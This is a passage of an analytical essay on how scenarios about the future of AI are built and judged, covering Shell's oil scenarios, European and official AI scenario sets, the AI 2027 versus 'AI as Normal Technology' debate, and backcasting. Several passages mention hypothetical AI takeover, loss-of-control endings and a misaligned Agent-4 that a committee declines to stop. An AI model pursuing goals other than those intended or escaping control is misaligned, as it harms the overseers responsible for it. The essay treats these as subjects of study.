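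At least one recent series of games was for officials. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, describes unclassified war games in which intelligence officers try out AI assistants on the kind of work they may do in future. The purpose of the games is to find out which uses of the assistants help. This is a more modest aim than exploring a race to superintelligence, and the findings are much easier to check.

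Snow Globe is a program in which language models can take over parts of a war game, including the roles of the players. An organiser could use it to run the same game hundreds of times, which would partly answer the complaint about replication. But the results would be evidence of how language models play officials, and someone would still have to compare that with how officials behave.

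## Scenario sets built on two uncertainties, from Shell to European AI policy

Players can repeat a game many times, but each session follows only one course of events. In the early 1970s, planners at the oil company Shell wanted managers to consider several courses at once, so they began to write scenarios in sets. Several official bodies now use sets of scenarios to describe the future of AI.

### Shell and the price of oil

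Pierre Wack worked for Shell's French company when it first tried scenarios. Wack (1985) recalls in *Scenarios* that he and his colleagues knew Herman Kahn's approach and wondered what it could do for a business, so here the debt to Kahn is documented. Shell's planning system looked only six years ahead and assumed the future would bring more of the same.

In 1970 the French team combined two uncertainties into four scenarios. France might have plenty of natural gas or little, and it might open its oil market or keep favouring national companies. The scenarios proved nearly useless. Managers already knew that both questions were open, and the scenarios suggested only simple strategies that contradicted one another.

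Wack decided that planners should first separate uncertainties from what he called predetermined elements. These are events that have already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences are still to come. If heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, for example, anyone who knows the river can say roughly when the water will reach each city downstream.

To find predetermined elements in the oil market, the team studied how much oil each exporting country had and how much money it could usefully spend. By Wack's account, no country had both ample reserves and ample use for the revenue. Saudi Arabia had the oil but would soon earn more than it could spend, so it had good reason to leave some in the ground. Meanwhile, demand for imported oil was rising fast. The team concluded that a shortage and much higher prices were practically certain.

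In September 1972 Shell's scenario team showed top managers six scenarios in two groups. In the first three, supply tightened in 1975, when a price agreement with the exporters was due for renegotiation, and either private companies, governments or nobody dealt with the problem. The other three assumed that there would be enough oil, and the team wrote them mainly to show how much would have to go right. One needed three "miracles": large finds in every oil region, exporters willing to use up their reserves, and no war or accident that required spare capacity. Shell's exploration staff gave each region a 30 per cent chance of the necessary finds. If the four regions were independent, the chance of success in all of them would be 0.3⁴, or less than 1 per cent.

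The crisis came in October 1973, about two years early. By then the team had made the disruption part of its surprise-free scenario. It had also added two "phantom" scenarios that delayed the crisis by five and fifteen years, so managers could judge how much they would regret preparing too soon. Wack admits that the team did not know when the crisis would come, how far prices would rise or how the various players would react. Understanding why the market was fragile was a considerable achievement, but the team had not forecast the embargo.

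In a book marking forty years of its scenarios, Shell (2013) claims that its decision makers were "mentally prepared for the worst", but Wack says that at most a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on what they heard in the 1972 presentations. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history by Andersson, treats the success story partly as a myth that Wack and his disciple Peter Schwartz helped to spread. It argues that Shell also used scenarios to influence governments and the public, at a time when oil exporters and *The Limits to Growth* were both describing oil as a limited resource. The archives contain almost nothing about the effects of burning fossil fuels, and the scenarios did not take up atmospheric carbon dioxide until the late 1980s.

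Wack still thought a set of scenarios needed a surprise-free baseline like Kahn's, even though it rarely came true, because managers who did not find their own expectations anywhere in the set would probably reject all of it. But he was willing to show that the baseline was impossible and replace it, which Kahn and Wiener had not done with their standard world.

### Four worlds from two uncertainties

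The four-box grid that disappointed Wack later became the best-known way to write scenarios. Wilkinson and Kupers, both formerly of Shell, say in *Living in the Futures* (2013) that such grids were never central to the company's method. People associate them with Shell because Schwartz, who ran its scenario team in the early 1980s, later promoted them at the consulting firm Global Business Network.

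A planner picks two questions that matter a great deal and whose answers nobody knows, gives each two contrasting answers, and writes a story for every combination. In the ferry town, the grid might look like this:

| | Passenger numbers grow | Passenger numbers fall |
|---|---|---|
| **The state pays for a bridge** | A busy bridge replaces the ferry | The town has an expensive, half-empty bridge |
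| **The state does not pay** | The ferry is overcrowded | The council struggles to keep one ferry running |

The grid stops the planner from writing four versions of the same future, and it has no middle option. Wilkinson and Kupers report that when Shell used sets of three scenarios in the mid-1970s, managers were tempted to take the middle one as a best guess, and that from 1989 the company usually wrote two.

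But the two questions may be connected. If the state pays for bridges only where traffic is growing, a half-empty bridge is very unlikely, yet it gets as much space as each of the other three worlds. It is also easy to leave out events that depend on neither question, such as a storm that wrecks the harbour.

Planners usually don't assign probabilities to the scenarios in these sets. One reason is that a planner who sees "60 per cent" beside one scenario may stop thinking about the others. Another is that the scenarios seldom cover every possibility. If "grow" means that passenger numbers rise by 3 per cent a year and "fall" means that they drop by 3 per cent, a town with steady numbers fits none of the four scenarios, so their probabilities would not add up to 100 per cent.

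The planner still has to decide how to spend money. Suppose a second boat costs 2 million and would save 10 million if the ferry became overcrowded, but nothing in the other three worlds. The boat is worth buying only if the probability of overcrowding is above 20 per cent. A reader with no other guidance may well treat the four worlds as equally likely, at 25 per cent each, and buy it. Leaving out the probabilities makes the reader estimate them, and the reader probably knows less than the author.

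Shell's planners also made judgements about probability. Wack calls the shortage scenarios of 1972 the "most likely outcome", and he argued that the three miracles were improbable. Wilkinson and Kupers, however, say that the planners insisted on plausibility and avoided probabilistic forecasts.

### From 512 combinations to ten endings

*Advanced AI: Possible Futures* (2025), a scenario set by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, draws openly on Shell's work. Its main text, *The future of AI*, arranges the scenarios by whether AI progress is fast or gradual and whether development is centralised under one dominant actor or spread across several competitors. The set has five scenarios, each with two endings, rather than the four that two such variables would normally give.

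| Core scenario | Initial yearly growth in the largest training run | Endings |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | 2.5 times | A bright winter; Decentralised mayhem |
| Big AI | 3 times | The agent economy; Silicon blackmail |
| Diplomacy | 3.25 times | Licensed utopia; Unstable pause |
| Arms race | 3.25 times | Hot war; Multipolar world |
| Take-off | 3.5 times | The cognitive revolution; Loss of control |

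The two variables are mostly a guide for readers. The Centre for Future Generations built the scenarios with morphological analysis, which lists the possible states of many factors, combines them in every way and removes the combinations that make no sense. The Centre began with 25 factors, kept nine that seemed important and reasonably independent of one another, and turned each of the nine into a yes-or-no question with a fairly exact definition. For instance, "Automated AI R&D" means that AI agents could make the whole research process at least three times as fast.

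Nine yes-or-no questions have 2⁹, or 512, possible sets of answers. The Centre describes four kinds of combination that it left out:

- Nobody has solved alignment, but AI cannot automate research either, so misalignment matters less.
- The United States and China are in an arms race although AI cannot automate research.
- One developer is at least a year ahead of all others, the American lead over China is under a year, and there is no treaty.
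- Powerful models are freely available, but nobody misuses them on a large scale.

The first two rules together involve three questions and allow five of the eight possible combinations of answers. The third rule allows seven of eight, and the fourth allows three of four. Together, the four rules leave 512 × 5/8 × 7/8 × 3/4, or 210, combinations. The Centre reduced these 210 to about ten by grouping stories that seemed to have similar consequences for policy. Most of the selection was therefore a matter of judgement, as the Centre more or less acknowledges.

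Some of the rules are also debatable. The Centre says it left out scenarios with freely available models and no large-scale misuse because misuse is more relevant to policy, "not because it is unlikely". That makes the set gloomier for a reason unrelated to what is likely to happen. The rule about arms races is doubtful too, since the United States and the Soviet Union raced to build hydrogen bombs even though these could not help anyone design better ones.

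Twenty experts from universities, civil society and government commented on the drafts. The Centre excluded people with direct ties to industry. It borrowed elements of Helmer's Delphi method, but collected written comments and held discussions instead of asking for repeated estimates. The first draft assumed that an arms race would lead to acute conflict. After experts described a long rivalry without war, the Centre wrote an ending for each outcome. Kokotajlo and Lifland were among the twenty, and the Centre generally used *AI 2027*'s forecast of computing power as an upper limit for its own figures.

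The Centre does not claim that others could reproduce its method. It warns that its expert group may lack some perspectives, that it left out most effects on particular industries, and that the latest developments before its April 2025 cutoff received no structured outside review.

A further problem is that one of Plateau's two endings contradicts the scenario's assumption that AI capabilities "hit a hard ceiling". In early 2027 a company, FrontierAI, gambles on a training run with five times the computing power of any public model. In one ending the gains are modest, AI shares crash, and cheap, useful products gradually spread. In the other, the run succeeds and capabilities pass the supposed ceiling. A competitor then releases a similar model for anyone to download, a research group removes its safeguards, and criminals use it to attack shops and local governments.

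This branch point depends on the result of a technical experiment, whereas *AI 2027* branches at a committee vote. Using an experiment is realistic, because luck will probably decide a good deal, but it means that policymakers cannot choose between the endings at that moment. In the second ending, they later have a chance to restrict open models and choose not to.

### Ten endings or one best guess

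The Centre's ten endings are more useful for testing a policy than the two in *AI 2027*. A ban on publishing powerful models might prevent Decentralised mayhem, but it could make Silicon blackmail worse, because in that scenario a few firms already control AI so completely that governments can't challenge them. A reader of *AI 2027* would have little reason to notice this conflict. The Centre also varies the pace of AI, which is nearly the same in both of *AI 2027*'s endings.

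Ten scenarios are a lot to remember, however, and Wack came to think that even Shell's six in 1972 were "far too many". Wilkinson and Kupers warn against contrasting a good future with a bad one, because readers learn nothing from the good one and don't want to explore the bad one. Several of the Centre's pairs come close to this contrast, as do the endings of *AI 2027*.

The greater loss is that nobody can grade the set as a whole. *AI 2027* described a single most plausible course, so its authors and critics could measure how far events lagged behind it. A set of ten very different endings will probably include one that looks somewhat like whatever happens. Individual scenarios can still become less plausible. In Plateau, agents still lose track during long tasks, and progress has levelled off further by late 2026. But by February 2026, according to METR figures cited in the Government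 Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), leading systems could complete software tasks of about 12 hours with 50 per cent success. This should make Plateau as written look considerably less likely, though progress could still level off later.

Readers also cannot work out probabilities by counting endings. When the Centre split its arms race scenario into two endings, it halved the share of the scenario's endings that involve war, but the chance of a real war stayed the same.

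The Centre decided against giving likelihoods because it wanted readers to take each possibility seriously. Yet one of its main conclusions is that non-disruptive scenarios are "unlikely", which is a forecast without a number. It could have asked its experts for the probability that the answer to each of the nine questions would be yes by 2030. That would have given readers forecasts to check without ranking the ten endings.

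### Official scenario sets

Like the Centre's scenarios, the official and international sets of 2026 avoid giving probabilities, but not all of them use two variables. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) is closest to the classic grid because it builds four futures for 2030 from advances in AI and trends in talent.

In the OECD working paper *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) vary only the pace of progress, which stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Each scenario has two variants with different mixes of abilities, such as an AI that is good at digital work but poor at physical tasks. They assign no probabilities, but report that the experts they consulted generally expected something like the middle two scenarios, though they interviewed only nine people. Hobbs and Docherty had also contributed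 to the Centre's scenarios, so the two sets are not fully independent.

The British set follows the Centre's method more closely, and the Centre cites the set's first edition to support its choice of method. For that 2023 edition, the Government Office for Science chose five uncertainties, each with two extremes. Of the 32 combinations, 13 passed a consistency check, and experts voted for the final five. The 2026 edition treats job losses and AI adoption as separate uncertainties, which brings the total to six, and scores each from 1 to 5. Its five scenarios leave out British government action so that departments can add their own policies and see what changes.

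Even the lowest capability score now means AI that is substantially better than in 2026. The OECD paper, whose evidence ends in October 2025, still treats it as plausible that AI progress will stop at roughly the existing level.

The British report says that judging likelihoods is outside its scope, but it also expects a few companies to go on dominating the most advanced AI. This implies that it does not expect its own Open Frontier scenario, in which many companies and countries compete at that level. The report also acknowledges that its scenarios generally assume more capable AI will be more widely used. None of the five describes a world in which AI becomes extremely capable but most organisations are slow to adopt it.

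## Smooth trend or sharp break: AI 2027 against AI as Normal Technology

The British set has no scenario in which AI is very capable but adopted slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan treat a similar future as the default. They describe what they see as the median outcome, but give no probabilities. The essay appeared in April 2025, two weeks after *AI 2027*, and they say the timing was a coincidence. *AI 2027* also starts from existing trends, but projects that they lead to superintelligence within a few years.

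### From a new method to a changed economy

Kapoor and Narayanan count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. Their main claim is that AI affects society when people use it, and that several slow steps separate laboratory research from that use. They call developing new methods invention and developing products innovation. Adoption is one person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the spread of adoption more widely.

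In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk at a World Bank conference, Narayanan divided diffusion into two steps and gave an example of each. The table's last column summarises the limits on speed that he and Kapoor describe in their essays.

| Step | Example | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Cost of computing; researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Products have to learn from real use, where errors are costly |
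| Early adoption | Individuals make simple apps with AI | People need time to change their habits and learn the risks |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Firms, laws and institutions have to change, often together |

The second limit explains why AlphaZero, a program that plays board games, needed only hours of games against itself to surpass people at chess, while self-driving cars took more than two decades. Cars also improve by driving and collecting data, but their developers could not safely speed this up by putting a million cars that drove badly on the road. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss two separate delays: developers have to wait for the data, and people may not want to be test subjects.

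A medical product can pass its tests and then fail in use. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool had looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in use it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which cannot help a doctor who has not yet noticed the illness.

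For the last step, Kapoor and Narayanan rely on the history of electricity. Factories gained little from electric motors for nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station. The gains came once owners had rebuilt their factories around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers.

From this, Kapoor and Narayanan predict that:

- AI's large economic effects will take decades and reach different industries at different times.
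- Organisations will go on adopting AI slowly wherever mistakes are dangerous.
- More and more of people's work will consist of controlling AI.
- AI will not do much better than trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

The last prediction is the easiest to test, but its wording matters. An AI system that persuades people to give money to charity would hardly count against it, because people often give willingly. Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that they have not settled how much to allow for minor human failings such as poor calibration.

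### Why AI 2027 expects a break

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of Kapoor and Narayanan's theses, including slow diffusion and the limits on speed. In *AI 2027*, the decisive changes happen inside one company, OpenBrain, where many of these limits hardly apply. OpenBrain can use Agent-3 for its own research without waiting for customers, hospitals or regulators. Research then speeds up until the company has AI that can do nearly any job. Such a system could learn a firm's unwritten habits much as a new employee does.

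Kapoor and Narayanan doubt the last part of this argument. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they argue that the main limits on what AI can do lie outside the technology, so a system cannot remove them by improving its own design. For example, a better model does not get a new drug through its trials or persuade a government to modernise air traffic control. This is convincing for any one improvement, but less so for millions of AI workers that could also design the trials, write the applications and run new firms without the old firms' habits.

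The disagreement affects how much weight a government should give to a short lead in AI. In *AI 2027*, the committee's main argument against stopping Agent-4 is America's short lead over China. Kapoor and Narayanan think that a lead of a few months means little if countries take decades to put AI to use, so they would consider the committee's worry misplaced.

### The same method with two quantities

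A surprise-free projection like Kahn and Wiener's looks calm or explosive depending on which trend the author chooses. Suppose income per head grows by 2 per cent a year, and the time horizon of AI systems doubles every four months. In three years there are nine periods of four months, so:

| Quantity | Calculation | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| Income per head | 1.02³ | 1.06 times as high |
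| Time horizon | 2⁹ | 512 times as long |

This turns the 12 hours that the best systems had reached in February 2026 into 6,144 hours, or about three years of full-time work. Neither calculation assumes any unexpected change, yet one results in people who are slightly richer and the other in machines that complete half of all software projects that would take one person three years.

AI could advance rapidly while the economy changes slowly. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a survey from August 2024 in which 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. If AI had done all of that 3.5 per cent instantly, people would have produced the same output in 96.5 per cent of the time, and output per hour would have risen by about 3.6 per cent (1 ÷ 0.965 ≈ 1.036). However capable AI became, it could not add more than this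 until people used it for more of their work. Usage has surely grown since the survey, but the gain is still limited by the share of working hours in which people use AI.

The time horizon therefore does not predict what will happen to society. A firm that needs 99 per cent success may get little from a system that can do three-year tasks but fails at half of them. The time horizon also does not measure whether anyone will trust the system with the work.

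The income trend doesn't settle the matter either. It already includes the effects of electricity, cars and computers, which is a good reason to expect that one more invention won't disturb it. But those inventions all left plenty of work that only people could do. If AI could do that work too, the trend would be a poor guide. In *ai is not normal technology* (2026), a critic on LessWrong makes a similar objection, granting that AI's effects may be gradual at first but arguing that Kapoor and Narayanan move too quickly from gradual effects to continuity with past technologies.

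### What the two groups agree on

In July 2025, members of both groups spent two days at a workshop looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher, then drafted a joint text, which both groups revised and published in Asterisk in November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

The comparison depends largely on the term "strong AGI", which both sides use to mean AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best people, and can do virtually everything people can do, faster and more cheaply. *AI 2027* agrees that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, or nearly until then. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within a decade, their own view will have failed. They don't expect this, because they think such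 a system would first have to learn from long use in the real world.

Both groups thought AI might outscore human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, yet might still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029. They expected the world in early 2029 to look much as it did in 2025, with people still doing most jobs. Both wanted independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, and thought a secret takeoff inside a company would be dangerous.

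The *AI 2027* authors accepted the statement about 2029 "only barely". Between the scenario's publication and late 2025, their median years for strong AGI had moved from 2028 to 2030 for Kokotajlo, from 2031 to 2035 for Lifland, and from 2031 to 2033 for their co-author Thomas Larsen. In *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives by April 2028 in both endings, so by late 2025 they thought a fairly ordinary 2029 was more likely than the scenario they had written. Lifland explained on the podcast AXRP (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that the scenario's timetable was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. It was therefore a reasonable baseline for Kokotajlo, the lead author, at first, but became less of one as his median moved later.

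### What would change their minds

Kapoor and Narayanan were puzzled when readers began to agree with them after the disappointing release of GPT-5 in August 2025, since their argument allows for rapid progress in AI. For the same reason, they say, an impressive new model should not count against their view.

The theory in "AI as Normal Technology" is consistent, but most news about AI would not count against it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor do name one development, AI that improves itself, that would make it more likely that they are wrong. They are also turning their project for testing AI agents into a warning system for abilities that could transform whole fields of work. If AI gained such abilities, that would not refute them, but it would show whether the barriers outside AI are as strong as they think.

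*AI 2027* focuses more on capabilities. It treats RE-Bench, the set of AI research tasks used in its forecasts, as important evidence of how close AI is to automating research. Slow progress leads its forecasters to move their dates later, as the change in their medians shows. It is harder to say what would make them give up the idea of a sharp break. The clearest test would be whether progress speeds up once AI does most of the research at a leading company. If it hardly did, that would count against their view much more than another year's delay.

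In the joint text, the two groups say they are working on measurements that could distinguish their views in advance. A reader asked them to name the evidence from the next two or three years that would most change each side's mind. The reader was right to ask, because a benchmark score that both groups expect cannot help anyone choose between their views.

### The evidence from 2026

Both groups had written that, before strong AGI, AI would not be able to work independently for long periods, but evidence against this soon emerged. In May 2026, Google claimed that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for 916.92 dollars. Kapoor and Narayanan, with three colleagues, pointed out that the prompt ran to thousands of lines and that Google had not released it, the code or the records of the run. The agents could also have copied one of the many simple operating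 systems that students have put online. But the researchers accepted that the experiment added to "mounting evidence" that agents can do some kinds of work for very long periods without getting stuck.

This favours those who extend the time horizon, though it doesn't show that the rest of the economy will follow. By May 2026, the journalist Derek Thompson had found American growth about average and unemployment below 5 per cent. Employment and wages were still rising even for radiologists, whom many people had expected AI to replace. He quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who says that AI still cannot do, from beginning to end, any job that existed in 2022, including translation.

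These figures fit Kapoor and Narayanan's view, but *AI 2027* also expected ordinary employment before strong AGI, so they are weak evidence for choosing between the two. Averages can also hide losses in particular occupations, and Kapoor and Narayanan mention substantial job losses among translators and copywriters. AI can evidently reduce the number of people employers need for a job without doing the whole job.

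Evidence about how much AI helps with AI research would be more useful, but estimates still differ widely. The AI Futures Project found that AI was helping less than the scenario had projected by then. This counts against the scenario's timetable, but it is little evidence about whether a takeoff would follow once AI could do nearly all of the research.

Thompson accepts that economic change will be slow but worries about cyberattacks and biological weapons. In reply, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. They rely instead on society becoming better at defending itself, and want governments to invest in this. The concession matters when choosing a baseline, because the delays that make economic change gradual do not protect against misuse.

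### Why expert panels do not settle it

Experts tend to expect less dramatic progress than the AI Futures Project does. Hobbs and colleagues consulted a small group of experts for the OECD paper, and most expected progress to slow or continue at its existing pace, whereas the project's forecasts depend on progress accelerating.

A larger exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, took place in late 2022. AI experts and people with strong forecasting records spent months trying to persuade one another about the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100.

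| Estimate | AI experts | Skilled forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Upper quartile | 12% | 1% |
| Median | 3% | 0.38% |
| Lower quartile | 0.25% | close to 0 |

The contrast with the race ending of *AI 2027*, in which almost everyone dies in 2030, is stark, but the scenario does not assign that ending a probability. The tournament also ended before most of the progress that led people to take short timelines seriously.

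Kapoor and Narayanan do not use the low numbers to support their own view. In an earlier essay they called such estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers", because the forecasters had no comparable past events to draw on and mostly did not use quantitative models. They also argued that a good record on ordinary questions can't show who is right about rare disasters. A forecaster who knew the true probability of every event but never gave a figure below 1 per cent could overstate the risk of extinction ten-thousandfold, yet his average Brier score would worsen by only about 0.0000003. They estimate that detecting the difference reliably would take around a trillion forecasts.

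Forecast dates for advanced AI also depend on how it is defined. Forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 95 per cent chance that AI would match people by 2040, but the question defined this as performance on exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Lifland's median of 2035 was for a different event, the arrival of an AI that could do virtually any job.

### Which future should be the default?

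*AI 2027* corrects a flaw in Kahn and Wiener's method by making a break part of the main story. Kahn and Wiener treated surprises as interruptions from outside and left them out of their standard world. *AI 2027* shows how one continuing trend could upset all the others, which a reader could hardly have learned from the standard world.

But the authors allowed only this kind of surprise. Their baseline has no war over Taiwan and no stall in AI progress, and people adopt AI about as fast as companies can supply it. The baseline therefore leans the other way, towards an early break that meets little resistance, as the authors' own medians also suggest.

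Kapoor and Narayanan's default is closer to Kahn and Wiener's. Kapoor and Narayanan decline to describe 2035 or 2045, and they think dated scenarios are meaningful only to people who already share the assumptions behind *AI 2027*. They add that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong about nearly everything. That is a strong reason to want a second scenario beside theirs. Kahn and Wiener, by contrast, wrote eight variations on their default.

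They also warn that a compromise between the two views could contradict itself. A scenario with a branch point would avoid this, because each ending could keep its own account of cause and effect. Both groups already point to roughly the same event, AI taking over AI research, and each could state how likely it thinks that is and what it expects to follow. Someone who gives it a 30 per cent chance within ten years should treat continuity as the default but also plan for a break.

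## Working back from a wanted future: soft energy paths and AI worldbuilding

The *AI 2027* team disagrees with Kapoor and Narayanan about which future is most likely. An author who uses backcasting instead chooses a desirable future and works back to the steps that could lead to it. The physicist Amory Lovins gave the method its first large example in 1976, in an argument about American energy policy. Since 2022, several organisations have similarly invited people to imagine good futures with AI.

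### Two paths for American energy

In *Energy Strategy*, Lovins (1976) compared two futures for the United States over the following fifty years. The "hard path" combined recent projections by federal agencies, Exxon and an electricity industry body. It relied on large, centralised plants, with 450 to 800 nuclear reactors and 500 to 800 huge coal-fired power stations by 2000. The "soft path" combined much more efficient use of energy with small renewable sources.

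Lovins complained that hard-path planners looked ahead "one power station at a time". He started from 2025, when the sun, wind and plant matter would meet virtually all of the country's energy needs. In reverse order, his steps were roughly these:

- From 2000 to 2025, total energy use falls as people replace wasteful buildings, cars and machines.
- By about 2000, Americans get twice as much use from each unit of energy. During the 1990s, soft technologies overtake the output that even the most optimistic federal plans expected from nuclear power.
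- Until then, modest amounts of cleanly burned coal fill the gap, mostly in small plants.
- In 1976, the government starts supporting efficiency and soft technologies at once, and phases out nuclear power, because cheap oil and gas will not last long enough to pay for a later change.

Lovins wanted neighbourhoods to store heat in shared hot-water tanks, which coal plants could heat at first and solar collectors later. Working backwards from a solar future gives planners a reason to choose a system that can make this switch, which they would not have if they thought only about next winter.

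He also did some accounting. Saving the equivalent of a barrel of oil a day generally cost less than $8,000 in investment, he estimated, while supplying it with new nuclear electricity cost $200,000 to $300,000. For transport, he compared the fuel he needed with the output of breweries and wineries, which produced 5 per cent as many gallons as the oil industry produced of petrol. A gallon of petrol holds 1.5 to 2 times as much energy as a gallon of alcohol, so replacing a third of the petrol takes

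(1/3 × 1.5) ÷ 0.05 = 10 to (1/3 × 2) ÷ 0.05 ≈ 13

times the output of the breweries and wineries. If vehicles became three times as efficient, that third would be enough for all of them.

Later readers can use this calculation to check the plan. It implies roughly 50 to 75 billion gallons of alcohol a year. In recent years American distillers have made about 15 billion gallons of fuel ethanol a year, using more than a third of the country's maize. Lovins wanted to use farm, forest and city waste instead of maize, but the comparison suggests this was one of the weaker parts of his plan.

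### What happened to energy use

The United States used about 75 quads (quadrillion British thermal units) of energy a year when Lovins wrote. He gave several other estimates for the year 2000 alongside his own.

| Estimate for 2000 | Quads |
|---|---|
| Most official projections | 130 to 170 |
| Institute for Energy Analysis, Oak Ridge | 101 to 126, more probably near the low end |
| Lovins's soft path | about 95 |
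| Lowest projection before a National Research Council panel | about 70, including 16 of solar energy |
| Actual use | about 99 |

The official projections implied growth of 2.3 to 3.5 per cent a year, and Lovins's figure implied 1 per cent. His figure was about 4 per cent too low, while the official ones were at least 30 per cent too high. But the analysts at Oak Ridge did just as well by working forwards, with better assumptions about population and the economy. So the result is stronger evidence against the official forecasts than for backcasting.

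Lovins's energy mix did not come about. Total use stayed fairly level after 2000 instead of falling steadily, and oil, gas and coal still supplied more than four fifths of it in the mid-2020s. The hard path did not come about either, since the country had only 104 reactors in 2000. The Penn State course page *'Soft' and 'Hard' Energy Paths* points out that the hard path also missed the shale gas boom, which took much of coal's market.

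It would be unfair to call the soft path wrong for this, because Lovins described what the country could do with aggressive support for soft technologies, which it mostly did not provide, and he called his proportions "only indicative and illustrative". For the same reason, nobody can claim that events proved him right. RMI, the institute he co-founded, wrote in 2026 that he had shown a soft path could supply energy more cheaply and securely, though "argued" would be more accurate than "shown". Critics disputed his claim from the beginning. *Soft vs hard energy paths*, a collection of ten critical essays, includes one that calls his path "too soft to travel".

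### Robinson's recipe

The Canadian researcher John Robinson coined the word "backcasting" in 1982, according to CIO Wiki, a reference site for managers. He defined it as concerned with how people can reach desirable futures, not with which futures are likely. The analyst starts from a chosen future and works back to find out whether it is physically possible and which policies would lead to it.

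Robinson (1990), in *Futures under glass*, proposed the method for changes over 20 to 100 years and applied it to national studies of environment and development. His procedure has six steps:

1. Decide what the study is for and what period and area it covers.
2. Turn the wanted future into goals, limits and numerical targets.
3. Describe the present system, including the energy and materials it uses.
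4. State what the study takes as given, such as population growth.
5. Build a path between the present and the end point, and check that its parts are consistent.
6. Work out the social, economic and environmental effects, compare them with the goals, and revise the path if they conflict.

Suppose the planner in the ferry town wants a bridge by 2036. Construction takes three years, planning permission two, and fundraising four, so the council has to begin in 2027. If the bridge costs 40 million and the town can raise at most 5 million a year, four years of fundraising bring in only 20 million. The planner then has to find another 20 million, accept a later date, or give up the bridge. She can work out these options without guessing how the council will vote.

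One of Robinson's 1982 papers was about biases in energy forecasting, which helps explain why he kept likelihood out of the method. A forecast of energy demand usually assumes that existing policies will continue. If an electricity company builds enough power stations to meet the forecast, it has good reason to sell all that electricity, which helps make the forecast come true. An alternative may look unlikely mainly because nobody has tried it. Robinson therefore wanted analysts to ask whether a future is possible and whether people want it before anyone dismisses it as improbable.

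That is sensible for a first look at the options, but a government with limited money eventually needs to estimate how likely each future is, because a possible and attractive future can be too unlikely to be worth preparing for.

### A contest for good futures with AI

In 2022 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, ran a contest for "plausible, aspirational" futures with AI. Future of Life Institute's *Worldbuilding competition* lists the premises that every entry had to accept:

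- The year is 2045, and artificial general intelligence (AGI) has existed for at least five years.
- Technology is advancing rapidly, and AI is transforming one sector after another.
- The United States, the European Union and China keep an uneasy balance of power, while India, Africa and South America are rising.
- Countries have avoided large wars, and no other disaster has struck the whole world.
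- Life in 2045 is no dystopia, and people have good reason to be hopeful.

Entrants had to supply a timeline from 2022 to 2045 with two events and one data point for each year, 72 entries in total. They also had to write two stories of 750 to 1,000 words about a day in somebody's life in 2045, answer questions in fewer than 250 words each, and make a video, picture or piece of music. There were thirteen questions, according to The Millennium Project's *2045 World Build Contest* (2022). The judges marked down timelines that covered fewer than 23 years and disqualified those that covered fewer than ten.

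About 500 groups or individuals registered, and 144 teams finished. The Institute chose twenty finalists and invited public comments before announcing the winners. First prize was $20,000, with two second prizes of $10,000 and fifteen smaller ones. The organisers increased the prizes for teams, so a winning team of five would share $40,000.

The contest resembles backcasting, but its organisers described a different origin. In the podcast *Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova on FLI's Worldbuilding Contest* (2022), Aguirre compared worldbuilding to how writers and film studios invent settings such as that of Star Wars. Coincidentally, Kahn's word "scenario" also came from Hollywood. The contest had one personal link to RAND's circle through Theodore Gordon, who had worked with Helmer on forecasting in 1964 and belonged to The Millennium Project's team, which shared fourth place.

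### Core Central, from the end to the beginning

"Core Central", by seven academics from two Cambridge research centres, won one of the second prizes, according to CSER's *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022) and a later Future of Life Institute podcast. In its 2045, a single AI system serves the whole world. People deal with it through human-looking avatars that work as teachers, doctors, therapists and companions. The avatars have some individuality but exchange information with the core system almost constantly. The team told CSER that their world "isn't perfect" and still has many problems, though AI is helping it move in the right direction.

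A reader can apply Robinson's question to this end state and ask what would have to come before it:

- For the avatars to treat patients and teach children everywhere by 2045, governments have to let one system handle information about all their citizens.
- The contest's premises put AGI in 2040 at the latest. By about then, the United States, the European Union and China have to agree on who controls the core, and each has to give up the idea of a separate system of its own.
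- Before they can rely on such an agreement, each needs a way to check that the others are not secretly building a rival. Inspectors and rules for them would probably have to be in place by the early 2030s.
- Before anyone connects the core to hospitals and schools, researchers have to know that it has the goals they intended. In the AI Futures Project's second scenario, the government used a rival company's AI to test Agent-4. A world with only one system would have no rival to use.

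The last two steps would need work in the 2020s and are much harder than building a friendly avatar. They are also harder to show in a story about a day in 2045, because the characters would probably take them for granted.

### Hopeful scenarios in 2025 and 2026

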